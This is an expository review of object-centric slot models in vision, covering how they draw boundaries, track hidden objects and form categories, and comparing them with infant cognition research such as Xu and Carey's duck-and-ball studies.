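Some of the best evidence about why slots misplace boundaries comes from artificial scenes in which researchers changed only the objects' surfaces. In *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) used an image-editing method to cover simple objects with painted patterns and left the backgrounds plain. MONet, an older model, mostly divided the pictures by colour, so a single slot could hold fragments of several objects. Slot attention did not merge distant objects, but it split some objects between slots.

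A larger encoder and decoder reduced the splitting. Changing only the length of the slot vectors did not help much, and very long vectors made training unstable. Keeping slots short limits what each can hold, which may encourage a slot to capture one whole object, but the rest of the network also affects whether it does.

Slot attention did worse when the walls, as well as the objects, had complicated patterns. Day, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction*, trained it on pictures of a virtual room containing three textured objects. It tended to group scattered patches of background that had similar colours or patterns, and it scored 0.28 on FG-ARI, or 0.34 with a larger network. Papa and colleagues probably didn't see this mistake because their plain backgrounds made it less likely.

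A slot can also draw an object's boundary correctly but describe the object poorly. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of object-centric model on five sets of artificial images, then changed one object in each test image. New colours and shapes usually had little effect on the boundaries. A new texture, taken from Hokusai's *Great Wave* print, lowered the boundary scores moderately in some cases.

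The slots' descriptions of objects suffered more than their outlines. Dittadi and colleagues trained a small network to read each object's properties from its slot. Its predictions stayed about as accurate for unchanged objects but were often much worse for the altered one. Retraining the small network on altered pictures did not help much, so the slot had probably lost some of the information. An auditor who sees a neat outline around an unfamiliar object might therefore trust a wrong description.

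Even so, better boundaries usually went with better descriptions. The rank correlation between boundary scores and accuracy on colour was 0.97 on CLEVR, but only 0.21 on a set of pictures of stacked blocks. All the images were artificial, and the objects' properties varied independently, which is rarely true of real things.

### Merged and split objects in photographs

In real photographs, slots sometimes merge several objects and sometimes split one. Bock and colleagues, for example, had difficulty with several people in one slot. Splitting happens because training rewards the model for reconstructing the picture, not for using one slot per object. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) points out that several slots can share an object as long as the reconstruction improves. The slots are then harder to interpret, because a person first has to work out which ones belong together.

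Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, try to repair this by merging slots that cover the same patches. If pᵢ and qᵢ are two slots' shares of patch i, their overlap is

Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ / Σᵢ (pᵢ + qᵢ − pᵢqᵢ)

Suppose a dog covers four patches and two slots each have half of every patch. Their overlap is (4 × 0.25) / (4 × 0.75), or one third. That is the largest possible value, because the shares of a patch can't add up to more than 1. If one slot instead has 95% of each patch and the other 5%, the overlap is about 0.05. The method merges the pair with the greatest overlap, recalculates, and continues until no pair exceeds a threshold that it estimates from the training data.

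Applying this to DINOSAUR after training raised mBO for individual objects on Pascal from 44.0 to 46.0, and using it during training as well raised the score to 47.8. The corresponding scores on MOVi-C were 42.4, 44.5 and 48.4. These gains are worthwhile for a method that adds no learned parts, and they suggest that split objects account for some of the errors in ordinary slot models.

Merging by overlap fixes slots that compete for the same region, but it can miss other splits. If one slot covers only the dog's head and another covers only its body, they share no patches, so their overlap is zero and they stay separate.

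On MOVi-E, which is similar to MOVi-C but has more crowded scenes, merging raised FG-ARI from 32.2 to 64.1. Chatzisavvas and colleagues don't count this as a success because FG-ARI is biased towards undivided pictures.

*Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) reports progress on both kinds of error. Its method separates the foreground from the background so that patterned backgrounds interfere less with the slots. The paper includes photographs in which objects of the same kind have separate slots without being split. These examples show that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

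Slots can draw boundaries where people do when the scene is simple and changes little. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), a robot used seven slots to divide each camera view into regions. In clean episodes, separate slots covered the cube, the goal marker and the robot's arm, while the largest slot covered 122 of the 196 patches, mostly the table. A person could use those regions to check what the robot was tracking. However, the cube and the marker were easy to tell apart by appearance, so the example doesn't test how slots handle two identical cubes.

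### Learning from motion

A defender of slots can reply that these errors come from what the models learned to predict, not from the slots themselves. Slot attention groups patches with similar features, and training determines which patches those are. If a model were trained to predict movement, patches that move together might acquire similar features even when their colours differ.

Day and colleagues' own model, OPPLE, gives this reply some support. It looks at two consecutive images of a room and predicts the third, using information about how the camera moved but no outlines. A network divides each image into masks that compete for pixels through a softmax, much as slots do. It also estimates the position, speed and rotation of each object, while another network estimates depth. OPPLE then moves every point according to the object it has been assigned to:

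m′ = R₀[R(m − x) + x + v − v₀]

Here m is the point's position relative to the camera, x is the object's centre, v is the object's velocity and v₀ is the camera's. R applies the object's rotation, and R₀ corrects for the camera's. If nothing rotates, the formula reduces to m′ = m + v − v₀, so every point on the object shifts by the same amount.

If the mask of a moving cube includes a piece of wall, OPPLE moves that piece along with the cube and draws it in the wrong place. The resulting error pushes the network towards a mask that leaves out the wall, even if the wall and the cube have the same pattern. Another network fills in areas that were out of view in the earlier image.

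On the textured rooms, OPPLE scored 0.58 on FG-ARI, while slot attention scored 0.28 to 0.34. Without the step that moves points, OPPLE's score fell to 0.23. The masks still competed in the same way, so the difference must come largely from learning to predict motion. Day and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like slot attention could replace the part of OPPLE that extracts objects.

They also replaced the built-in equations for rigid motion with small learned networks. The FG-ARI score stayed at 0.58, but the correlation between estimated and true depth fell from 0.92 to 0.33. Finding the boundaries therefore didn't require the exact rule for rigid motion. OPPLE also doesn't require each object to be connected, so Day and colleagues suggest that cohesion may be less important than Spelke's other principles. Rooms with only three moving objects are a weak test of that idea, because separate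 objects have few chances to move alike.

Learning from motion does not always help. AMD, another model in the same comparison that learned from motion, scored only 0.19. Day and colleagues think AMD concentrated on the large shifts near the edges of the picture when the camera turned.

A person carrying a cup poses a different problem because the hand and the cup move together. EISEN, introduced in *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (2022), handles this in stages. It learns from pairs of points. If one point moves and the other doesn't, they probably belong to different objects, and if neither moves, EISEN learns nothing from the pair. In videos of robot arms moving objects, EISEN mainly learned to recognise the arm, which moved most often, in the first round of training. Once it could find the arm in a still picture, it could subtract the arm from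 the moving region and treat what remained as another object. Mean overlap rose from 0.336 after the first round to 0.551 after the third.

Yet EISEN, which learned from motion, scored only 0.334 on SpelkeBench, apparently because it hadn't seen enough kinds of scene. PSI learned from three million video clips covering a much wider range of objects and places. A version of PSI trained without movement codes scored 0.576 instead of 0.681, so motion seems to help even with that much data. Model size matters less. A version with 100 million parameters, a seventieth as many as the full model, still scored 0.617 with slightly fewer prediction steps, close to SAM2's score.

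*Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2025) applies a similar idea to driving videos, using optical flow and simple clustering to train an image network. The network did better than rivals at judging depth, detecting objects in 3D and predicting which parts of a space are occupied. These results suggest that it learned useful features from motion, but they don't measure whether its boundaries match the ones people see. Researchers could train a slot model on PSI's videos, with motion as the target, and test it on SpelkeBench to find out whether the slots or their training cause the mismatch.

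## Whether models keep track of objects that are hidden or break apart

Suppose a person inspecting a video model sees that slot 3 covers a red ball and labels the slot "ball". The ball then rolls behind a box. If slot 3 covers the box from then on, the label is wrong in every later frame, and editing the slot to correct the ball will change the model's description of the box. This can happen even when every mask has accurate boundaries, because the objects assigned to slots can switch between frames.

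### How a hidden ball turns into a box

A video slot model starts each frame with the slots from the previous frame, and slot attention corrects them using the new image. When a ball moves behind a box, no patch of the image shows the ball, but slot attention still updates its slot at full strength.

A variant of the earlier worked example shows what happens when the ball is hidden. Each patch has two features, redness and brownness. The ball's slot starts at (1, 0) and the box's slot at (0, 1). The only visible patches are four from the box, each (0, 1). The sharpness is still 5. Instead of using a GRU, the update sets each slot to half its old value plus half its new average.

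In the first frame where the ball is hidden, each box patch has a match score of 0 with the ball's slot and 5 with the box's slot. The exponentials of these scores are 1 and 148.4, so the ball's slot gets a 0.7% share of each patch. Slot attention then divides each slot's shares by their sum, so the four patches each get a weight of 0.25 in the ball's slot. The slot's new average is therefore (0, 1), which represents only the box.

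| Hidden frame | Ball's slot at the start | Its share of each box patch | Ball's slot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.7% | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.50) | 7.6% | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | 22.3% | (0.125, 0.875) |

After three frames, seven-eighths of the slot's content comes from the box. When the ball reappears, its patches match this slot at 0.125 instead of 1 (before multiplying by the sharpness), so they will go to any spare slot that contains slightly more red. A trained GRU may keep more than half of the old value at each frame, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

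*TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) calls the gradual change "state drift" and the resulting swap an "identity switch". In one of its videos, a capsized kayak hides the kayaker, and the kayaker's slot moves onto the hull. According to the paper, one cause is that the decoder gives every slot at least a small part in rebuilding every patch, so training can reward a hidden object's slot for helping to rebuild something else.

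Designers can try to repair swaps afterwards by pairing the most similar slots in neighbouring frames. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) notes that VideoSAUR, the 2023 system, may need this step. An auditor would then have to trust the pairing as well as the slots.

### Training slots to stay the same

*Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* introduced SlotContrast, which adds a penalty when a slot changes too much between frames. For a slot s at frame t, the penalty is

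ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(sₜ₋₁, sₜ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(sₜ₋₁, s′)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum runs over the other slots s′ in a whole batch of videos, and τ sets how strict the comparison is. The penalty is small when a slot resembles its own previous state more than it resembles any other slot.

On MOVi-C, adding the penalty raised FG-ARI over whole videos from 49.7 to 69.3 and mBO from 27.4 to 32.7. For objects that disappeared completely at some point, mBO rose by about the same amount, from 16 to 21, but remained much lower.

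These objects probably remain difficult partly because the penalty compares only neighbouring frames. In the worked example, the ball's slot has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its previous state after the first hidden frame, then 0.89, then 0.98. Each step looks fairly consistent, but the final slot has a similarity of only 0.14 with the original. The penalty also discourages the ball's slot from resembling the box's slot, which counteracts this drift, but it doesn't require the slot to represent a ball when the ball returns.

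Dual-State Slot Attention, which keeps appearance and identity in separate vectors, does somewhat better. Tran and colleagues tested their model on 53 MOVi-C clips in which an object disappeared completely and came back. It scored 30.1 on mBO, against 21.6 for SlotContrast and 28.6 for the newer RandSF.Q. The lead over RandSF.Q is small, and scores for whole clips also reflect everything that stayed in view. The advantage is clearer on the real videos of YouTube-VIS, where the model scored 30.8 on HOTA, a measure out of 100 that combines the accuracy of masks with the consistency of identities, against 21.4 for RandSF.Q. Tran and colleagues still list long, severe occlusion as an open problem.

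### Leaving a hidden slot alone

A more direct repair is to stop updating a slot when its object is out of sight. Nguyen and colleagues give each slot an activation α between 0 and 1, which the model estimates in every frame:

sₜ = α s̃ₜ + (1 − α) sₜ₋₁

Here s̃ₜ is the slot that ordinary slot attention would produce. If α is 0.05 in the first hidden frame of the example, the ball's slot moves only from (1, 0) to (0.975, 0.025). The same α also reduces the slot's contribution to the reconstructed image. The model gets no labels showing when objects are visible. Training penalises high average activation, so a slot that isn't helping to reconstruct the image tends to switch off.

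Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on OVIS, a collection of crowded real videos in which objects often disappear. It averaged 36.2 on HOTA, and the best earlier model scored 8.1. Their breakdown by length of disappearance shows that only part of this gain comes from handling hidden objects:

| Longest time out of sight | Best earlier model, HOTA | With activation, HOTA |
|---|---|---|
| Never hidden | 7.2 | 36.6 |
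| 1–10 frames | 4.7 | 30.3 |
| 11–20 frames | 4.0 | 27.5 |
| More than 20 frames | 3.7 | 23.7 |

The earlier model did very badly even on objects that were never hidden, so most of the difference must come from better tracking in general. Long disappearances lowered the new model's score by about a third and the earlier model's by about half. These figures come from one training run of each model.

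Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, measured how often an object returns to the slot it had before, which is what an auditor most needs to know. Their model, iSEE, builds on SlotContrast. For each slot, it compares the attention that the slot receives near its last position with the highest value so far in the clip. If the ratio falls below a threshold, the model freezes the slot's description of appearance. It unfreezes the description when strong attention returns anywhere in the frame, with a higher threshold so that a brief glimpse isn't enough.

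While the object is hidden, the slot's position keeps changing. A component called a walker follows whatever is visible where the object disappeared, such as a cone that has dropped over it. The walker learns only from where objects reappear, so it needs no labels.

The main test, LA-CATER, consists of computer-generated videos in which other objects block, cover or carry a target. The table gives the percentage of disappearances after which the target returned to its old slot in videos with a still camera. RAM is a tracker trained on labelled boxes, identities and visibility.

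| Time out of sight | SlotContrast | iSEE | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–1.0 seconds | 63.4 | 95.1 | 90.2 |
| 1.0–2.1 seconds | 27.3 | 86.4 | 95.5 |
| 2.1–4.2 seconds | 20.4 | 91.8 | 85.7 |
| 4.2 seconds or more | 23.9 | 77.5 | 88.7 |

Freezing accounts for most of the improvement. Adding only freezing to SlotContrast raised the overall figure from 32.2% to 77.6%, and the complete system reached 86.3%.

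iSEE also locates objects that move while hidden. When a cone carried the target away, the predicted position was close enough on 78.7% of hidden frames, by a fairly lenient standard. Assuming that the target had stayed where it vanished gave 41.9%. Children pass a search test of this kind only in the last of Piaget's stages, though they have to infer where the toy went and then go and find it, whereas iSEE only has to follow the cone.

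The results are much weaker on real driving videos. Cars in KITTI returned to their old slot after 48.4% of disappearances, compared with 29.0% for SlotContrast and 87.1% for RAM. If someone had labelled the cars, more than half of those labels would be wrong or missing after the cars passed behind something. Paudel and colleagues also show that a hidden object's slot can attach itself to a similar object nearby, which is a serious weakness on a road full of similar cars.

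Freezing also helps an audit because iSEE records when it has frozen a slot, so a person could see that the entry "ball" now refers to something out of sight. In an ordinary slot model, nothing distinguishes a slot whose object is hidden from one that has moved to something else.

### An infant test for a model with object units

Another way to test a model for object permanence is to use the violation-of-expectation method and check whether impossible events produce larger prediction errors than possible ones. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues tested a model called PLATO this way in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022).

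PLATO describes each object with a separate code of 16 numbers and predicts the codes for the next frame from the objects' histories and interactions. It then turns the prediction into an image. The squared difference between that image and the real frame, added up over the video, is the model's "surprise". If I is the total for the impossible videos in a matched set and P is the total for the possible ones, the relative surprise is

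(I − P) / (I + P)

PLATO's score averaged 0.044 on events in which a ball passed behind one pillar and came out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. The impossible versions therefore produced roughly 9% more error than the possible ones, since error totals of 109 and 100 would give a score of 0.043.

The team made the impossible videos by cutting up possible ones and rejoining the pieces at a shared frame. Both kinds contain exactly the same images and the same pairs of neighbouring images, so a model has to carry information across the cut to pass and can't just react to one strange image. This controls for visual novelty more tightly than most infant experiments can.

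Piloto and colleagues tested whether object units matter by building a "flat" model that describes the whole scene with a single code of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes combined. Its prediction network had about four million more adjustable numbers than PLATO's. The table shows how often the impossible videos produced more surprise than the possible ones, averaged over five training runs. Guessing would give 50%.

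| Principle | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move on continuous paths | 89.1% | 71% |
| Objects keep their direction unless something changes it | 72.7% | 69% |
| Objects don't pass through each other | 71.9% | 50% |
| Hidden objects continue to exist | 67.8% | 51% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 65.6% | 49.3% |

Without further training, PLATO also gave the right answer 97% of the time in one version of the drawbridge test and 79% in another. The test used a separate set of videos modelled on the experiment by Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman.

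However, PLATO did not find or track the objects itself. Piloto and colleagues gave it the true mask of each object's visible part and an index that kept each object in the same place in the model's memory from frame to frame. PLATO still had to remember an object whose mask had disappeared, but when the object returned, the index identified it. Slot models fail to match a returning object to the one that disappeared.

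The flat model had no separate units to which it could assign the supplied masks or index, so PLATO's advantage may come partly from the tracking and not only from the units. As Piloto and colleagues point out, masks and tracking are not enough by themselves, since PLATO showed no effect before its prediction network was trained. But this doesn't show how well PLATO would do if it had to produce the masks and tracking itself.

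They suggest that object units help mainly by leading a model to learn rules that also apply to new events. In preliminary experiments with training videos closer to the test videos, the gap between models with and without these units was considerably smaller. If that explanation is right, a model with enough varied experience might learn object permanence without object units.

### Permanence without object units

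*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model can keep track of hidden objects. Its model, V-JEPA, has no slots, masks or object codes. V-JEPA trains on ordinary videos with parts hidden, and it predicts its own learned description of those parts instead of their pixels. For the infant-style tests, it predicts the description of the next few frames, and its surprise is the distance between that prediction and the description of the actual frames.

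V-JEPA picked out the impossible video from pairs of possible and impossible ones 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A version trained on only 128 hours of video scored over 70% on each principle tested in IntPhys.

Garrido and colleagues compared five trained copies of a smaller version of V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks, because some tests contain accidental clues that even an untrained network can pick up.

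| Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence, IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence, InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Object permanence, GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuous paths, IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Continuous paths, GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Support, GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |

V-JEPA did not reliably beat untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. It also processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it can't represent a ball that stays behind a box for a minute. The scores are somewhat inflated because Garrido and colleagues chose the length of video before each prediction that gave the best result for each model and principle. Their tests did not include IntPhys 2 (2025), a newer benchmark with more complex artificial scenes.

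Still, a model can respond to violations of object permanence without built-in object units. The flat model probably failed more because of its training than because it lacked such units. It learned its codes by reconstructing pixels, and Garrido and colleagues found that VideoMAEv2, a large model that predicts pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA also learned from natural videos, which are much more varied than PLATO's artificial scenes.

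V-JEPA's success is less useful to an auditor because a surprise score shows that information about the hidden ball affects the model's predictions, but not where the model stores that information. It could be spread over thousands of numbers that also describe the box and the wall. If so, an auditor who wanted to change the ball's colour in the model's memory would have no separate entry to edit. PLATO has such an entry, but only because people separated the objects in advance.

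iSEE is closer to what an auditor needs, since it forms its own units and keeps them through many disappearances. But a slot that comes back to the right object doesn't show that the rest of a model expects the object to exist while it is hidden. Someone could test this by training a predictor on iSEE's slots, showing it Piloto and colleagues' spliced videos, and checking whether the error appears in the slot of the object that vanished.

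### When one object becomes two

A label can also go wrong when an object breaks. Infants of 10 and 12 months lose track of quantity when someone splits a cracker, but none of the machine tests above includes a comparable event. PLATO's five principles leave out cohesion, as do the properties that Garrido and colleagues tested. In LA-CATER, objects disappear behind, inside or underneath others but never break.

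*SlotPi* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer by applying slots to flowing liquids and to objects moving in them. Its model predicts how slots will change, using equations based on the physics of energy and momentum. For the liquids, however, the paper measures how accurately the model predicts the flow. A good score doesn't show whether one slot follows a body of water when it divides, or whether two slots become one when streams meet.

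When a cracker breaks, its two halves at first look the same and lie close together, so slot attention would probably cover both with one slot. As they move apart, a spare slot might take one half, and small differences in position would determine which half kept the old slot. SlotContrast's penalty could delay the switch to two slots, because it discourages slots from having similar contents and the halves look alike. iSEE's freezing rule might not respond at all, since a fall in attention triggers it and both halves are still visible. These are predictions from the designs, and an experiment with objects that split on screen could easily check them.

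It is also unclear what a slot should do when an object vanishes or splits. Evidence from adults suggests that people partly discard the old record and partly keep it. *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory* (Balaban, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of adults watching objects pass behind a screen. One signal rises with the number of objects a person is holding in mind and dips briefly when the person loses track of them. It dipped when an object inexplicably vanished or appeared behind the screen. Earlier experiments had found the same dip when one object split into two, but not when the halves already had different colours.

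Balaban and colleagues also describe a study by Mitroff and colleagues in which a shape containing a letter split as it moved. People still recognised the letter faster when it reappeared in one of the pieces, so some of the original record survived.

In the scalp recordings, adding a visible hole behind the screen prevented the loss of tracking, even though the objects moved the same way. People also appeared to keep counting the object that had fallen in. A slot model that reacts only to what is visible would respond in much the same way with or without the hole.

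For an audit, whether the model records the break may matter more than which half keeps the old slot. If the model doesn't record it, the label "cracker" stays on one half, and a person reading the list can't tell that the entry now describes a smaller thing or that another entry came from it.

### Abilities tested one at a time

Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, compare machine tests with research on people and animals. They distinguish between dividing a scene by visual cues, grouping things by how they behave, and recognising what an object can be used for. They conclude that existing benchmarks can detect these abilities separately but can't detect when a system fails to combine them. They add that researchers who give a model the output of an ability it lacks are doing the hard part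 for it. That criticism fits PLATO, which is given object masks.

An infant in the drawbridge experiment has to separate the box from the table, remember the box once the screen hides it, and expect the screen to stop, all within one event. Infants can also learn by handling things, as when they bang a ball that seemed to pass through a wall. V-JEPA learns only from videos and cannot take actions into account.

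## Whether learned concepts match human categories

A slot that stays on the same ball as it rolls behind a box keeps track of that particular object, but doesn't record what kind of object it is. Infants may go through a similar stage. Some evidence suggests that they can keep track of how many objects are hidden months before they can use the difference between a ball and a duck to work out that there are two.

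### A duck, a ball and a screen

Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, showed 10-month-olds a small stage with a screen on it. A toy duck came out from one side of the screen and went back, then a foam ball came out from the other side and went back. The toys alternated several times, but the infants never saw both at once. The experimenter then removed the screen to reveal either both toys or only one. An adult would be surprised to see only one.

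Infants prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one, so the test was whether seeing the toys alternate would weaken that preference. A baseline group saw only the final displays. Another group saw the duck and the ball side by side before the alternation began. The table gives average looking times in seconds, with 16 infants per group. The 12-month-olds took part in a later experiment, where the hidden objects were bottles, balls, cups and books.

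| What the infants saw first | One object revealed | Two objects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, nothing (baseline) | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 months, toys in turn | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 months, both toys together, then in turn | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 12 months, nothing (baseline) | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 12 months, objects in turn | 8.7 | 7.7 |

The 10-month-olds who saw the toys one at a time still preferred to look at two toys, as if they had seen neither beforehand. Seeing both toys together removed this preference, so infants of this age could remember two hidden toys. By 12 months, seeing the toys one at a time was enough to remove it. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, found the same change when infants reached into a box for hidden objects, so the result is less likely to depend on looking times.

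The younger infants did notice that the toys differed. In another experiment, each toy paused in view, and infants who saw only ducks grew bored while those who saw a duck and a ball did not. So infants can notice a difference without concluding that there are two things. Xu and Carey suggest that infants start with a single general concept, a bounded physical object, and acquire kinds such as "duck" later. They call this the object-first hypothesis and say their results fit it but don't establish it. They also can't tell whether the 12-month-olds relied on kinds or only on shapes.

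Infants' concepts of kinds of objects may be related to the words they understand. In a group of 23 ten-month-olds, parents of 10 said their child understood at least two of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book". Those 10 infants looked equally at one object and two, while the other 13 kept the usual preference for two. Xu and Carey treat this as preliminary, since learning words might help infants form concepts of kinds, or having those concepts might help them learn words.

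What kind of thing an object is helps determine how long it exists. A car that is crushed into a lump stops being a car, though its metal remains. If a slot tracked that metal perfectly, an auditor's label "car" would stay on the slot after the car was gone.

A video slot model would probably pass the duck-and-ball test, because slots follow appearance and the toys look different. But it might also give two slots to one cup that is red on one side and white on the other, so passing wouldn't show that the model represents kinds. A better test would compare a change of kind with an equally large change within a kind. Infants of 12 months seem to use differences between kinds to count objects, but ignore similar differences within a kind, such as those between two cups. As Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) point out, though, objects of different kinds usually differ in more ways, which could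 explain the result. Researchers testing a model could control for this by choosing pairs whose slots are equally far apart.

### Whether infants are counting objects at all

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suspected that infants could do more than the task showed, because it makes them compare one event with another. Wilcox and Chapa later put a transparent panel behind the screen, so the toys were still behind something when the screen came down. With the panel in place, infants of nine and a half months reacted when only the ball was there.

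Lin, Stavans and colleagues (2024), in *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects*, review this result and a stranger one, in which 12-month-olds saw two cups with different patterns emerge in turn from behind a screen. The infants showed no surprise when the screen was lowered to reveal no cup at all, apparently because they had no expectation about what would be there.

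To explain this, Lin and colleagues propose two mental systems. One keeps a file on each object, but can open a second file only if the objects differ in category or in broad location, such as behind the screen or beside it. The other predicts physical events and also uses features such as size and colour. If the two systems have different counts of the objects at the end of an event, the infant keeps no usable record. If this is right, any difference in category should help, even a temporary one.

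Lin and colleagues tested this with 14-month-olds, using two cylinders that differed only in colour and pattern. The infants first saw one cylinder resting on a base and the other holding the base up. When the cylinders later emerged in turn from behind a screen, the infants expected two objects. In a second experiment, 9-month-olds also expected two objects after seeing still displays of block-shaped and cylinder-shaped objects. Both results count against the view that only lasting kinds can help infants tell objects apart, since having once held something up does not make an object a different kind of thing.

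Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, doubt that infants track objects. They think infants learn how patterns of features usually change, without any idea that a pattern belongs to one lasting thing. They compared the two-system theory with six types of experiment and found that the feature-based system alone predicts what infants expect in five. In the sixth, infants expect nothing, and neither system's own prediction is right. The researchers suggest that infants have not learned what follows that sequence of features. They also reinterpret the experiments with two separate screens, noting that two screens have more visible edges than one and that infants could learn to associate this difference with what appears later.

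In a stricter proposed test, a child plays with several identical-looking toy fire engines, only one of which has a working siren, and then has to put them away. A child who understands that one particular engine has the siren should prefer a box with compartments, to avoid mixing it up with the others.

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill replies to Hildebrandt and colleagues in his lecture slides, *Ramiro's Challenges*. He points out that they accept that any visible difference in number comes with some difference in features. If so, no experiment on perception could exclude features as the explanation, and demanding one rules out perceptual tracking of objects before any evidence is collected. He argues that experiments can only compare particular theories, and that the experiment with the rod behind the block was convincing because it contradicted the theories of its time.

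Hildebrandt and colleagues also argue that an object file can't explain how a scene is divided into objects, because there must already be an object for the file to be about. Butterfill accepts this, and says that Spelke's principles determine objects' boundaries and identities before any file opens. This is a reasonable answer, and another weakness of the feature account is that it can fit almost any result. It could explain the two cylinders, for example, by counting an object's earlier role as one more feature. But infants may still succeed at some of these tasks without any concept of an object.

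Results from machine learning give that possibility some support. Hildebrandt and colleagues cite networks that predict the next frame of a video without separate object units, and V-JEPA's later success with hidden objects is another example.

### What children take a word to mean

Auditors label slots with words such as "cup", and children learning words have definite preferences about what a word covers. If an adult points at a truck and says "truck", a child usually takes the word to mean the whole truck, not its wheels or colour. The psychologist Ellen Markman called this the whole-object assumption. Most of the evidence comes from children over 18 months, though one study found the same preference at 12 months.

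Children who already have a name for an object can set aside the assumption that a new word refers to the whole object. In a study by Markman and Wachtel, three-year-olds heard a new word and had to say whether it meant a pictured object or one of its parts. They chose the part 20% of the time when the object was unfamiliar and 57% when it was familiar.

Children also have to decide what else a word applies to. They tend to extend an object's name to other objects of the same shape, even if the colour, size or material differs. Psychologists call this the shape bias and disagree about its source. Some think children learn to associate names with shapes, while others think children are looking for things of the same kind and use shape as the best available clue.

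Children rely on shape much less when learning words for substances than for solid objects. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) taught two-year-olds new words for unfamiliar solid objects and for unfamiliar substances, such as creams and gels, arranged in distinctive shapes. The children then chose whether each word also applied to something with the same shape in a different material or to pieces of the same material. They mostly matched solid objects by shape and substances by material. Children who hadn't yet learned the grammar that separates "a cup" from "some sand" also mostly matched substances by material.

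An auditor can compare a model's categories with the ones people use. A category for "cup" should include cups of any colour, seen at any distance and from any angle, and a category for coffee should not depend on shape.

### Categories in the infant brain

Brain imaging suggests that some category structure exists long before 12 months. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues scanned more than 100 awake two-month-olds as they looked at pictures, and scanned many again at nine months. The pictures came from 12 categories, including cats, birds, rubber ducks, shopping carts and trees, according to Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026). At two months, activity in a high-level visual area on the underside of the brain already differed by category. A neural network's internal representation had a similar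 structure, which suggests that a learner could learn the relevant features from the statistics of what it sees.

The scans reported in Scimex's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* show that pictures of cats and pictures of trees produce different patterns of activity. They do not show that infants use the difference to decide what to expect or how many things there are, so the article goes further than the evidence when it concludes that infants can categorise objects at that age. Xu and Carey made the same point about older habituation studies, in which young infants grow bored with a series of toy animals and become interested again when shown a cup. Such infants may be responding to what animals look like without thinking of each one as an animal. The same distinction applies to models, because an entry in a concept inventory is defined as something the model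 both tells apart and uses.

Infants' gaze is even less informative. *Relating Infant Fixations to Adult Cortical Activation Patterns* (2025) compared infants' gaze with adults' brain activity and found almost no match with high-level visual areas. But adults' own gaze hardly matched those areas either, and adults have categories, so the mismatch doesn't show that infants lack them.

### How slots become categories

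A slot describes one object in one picture. It belongs to a category only once something groups it with slots from other pictures. Without labels, the usual method is clustering.

Suppose each slot has just two numbers, one for shape and one for shade. Cups have a shape value of 0 and shoes have 1, while dark things have a shade value of 0 and pale things have 2. Four objects then have these slots:

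- dark cup: (0, 0)
- pale cup: (0, 2)
- dark shoe: (1, 0)
- pale shoe: (1, 2)

The k-means method looks for groups that minimise the total squared distance between the slots and their group's centre. Grouping the cups together and the shoes together puts each slot 1 away from its centre, for a total of 4. Grouping the dark things together and the pale things together puts each slot 0.5 away, for a total of 1. The method therefore sorts by shade, and both groups contain a cup and a shoe.

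The method is working correctly, but the groups it finds depend on how much each property spreads the slots apart, and that depends on training. If the shape values were 0 and 4 instead of 0 and 1, sorting by kind would still give a total of 4, but sorting by shade would give 16, so the method would group the slots into cups and shoes. Training a model to rebuild pixels favors recording the shade of a big object prominently, because shade affects the error much more than a detail such as a cup's handle does.

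Such a model also has to record how large each object appears in the picture, so a cup and a shoe that are both near the camera may end up together in a cluster of large things. Viewpoint causes similar trouble, because a cup looks circular from above but not from the side. People might find a pattern in each cluster, but the patterns would be "pale", "close" and "seen from above" instead of "cup".

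In video, a cup's size in the picture changes as it comes closer while its real shape stays the same, so a model could learn to separate the two. Several video models already reserve part of each slot for properties that stay constant. But a red cup stays red throughout a video, so constancy would not teach a model to ignore colour when deciding what counts as a cup.

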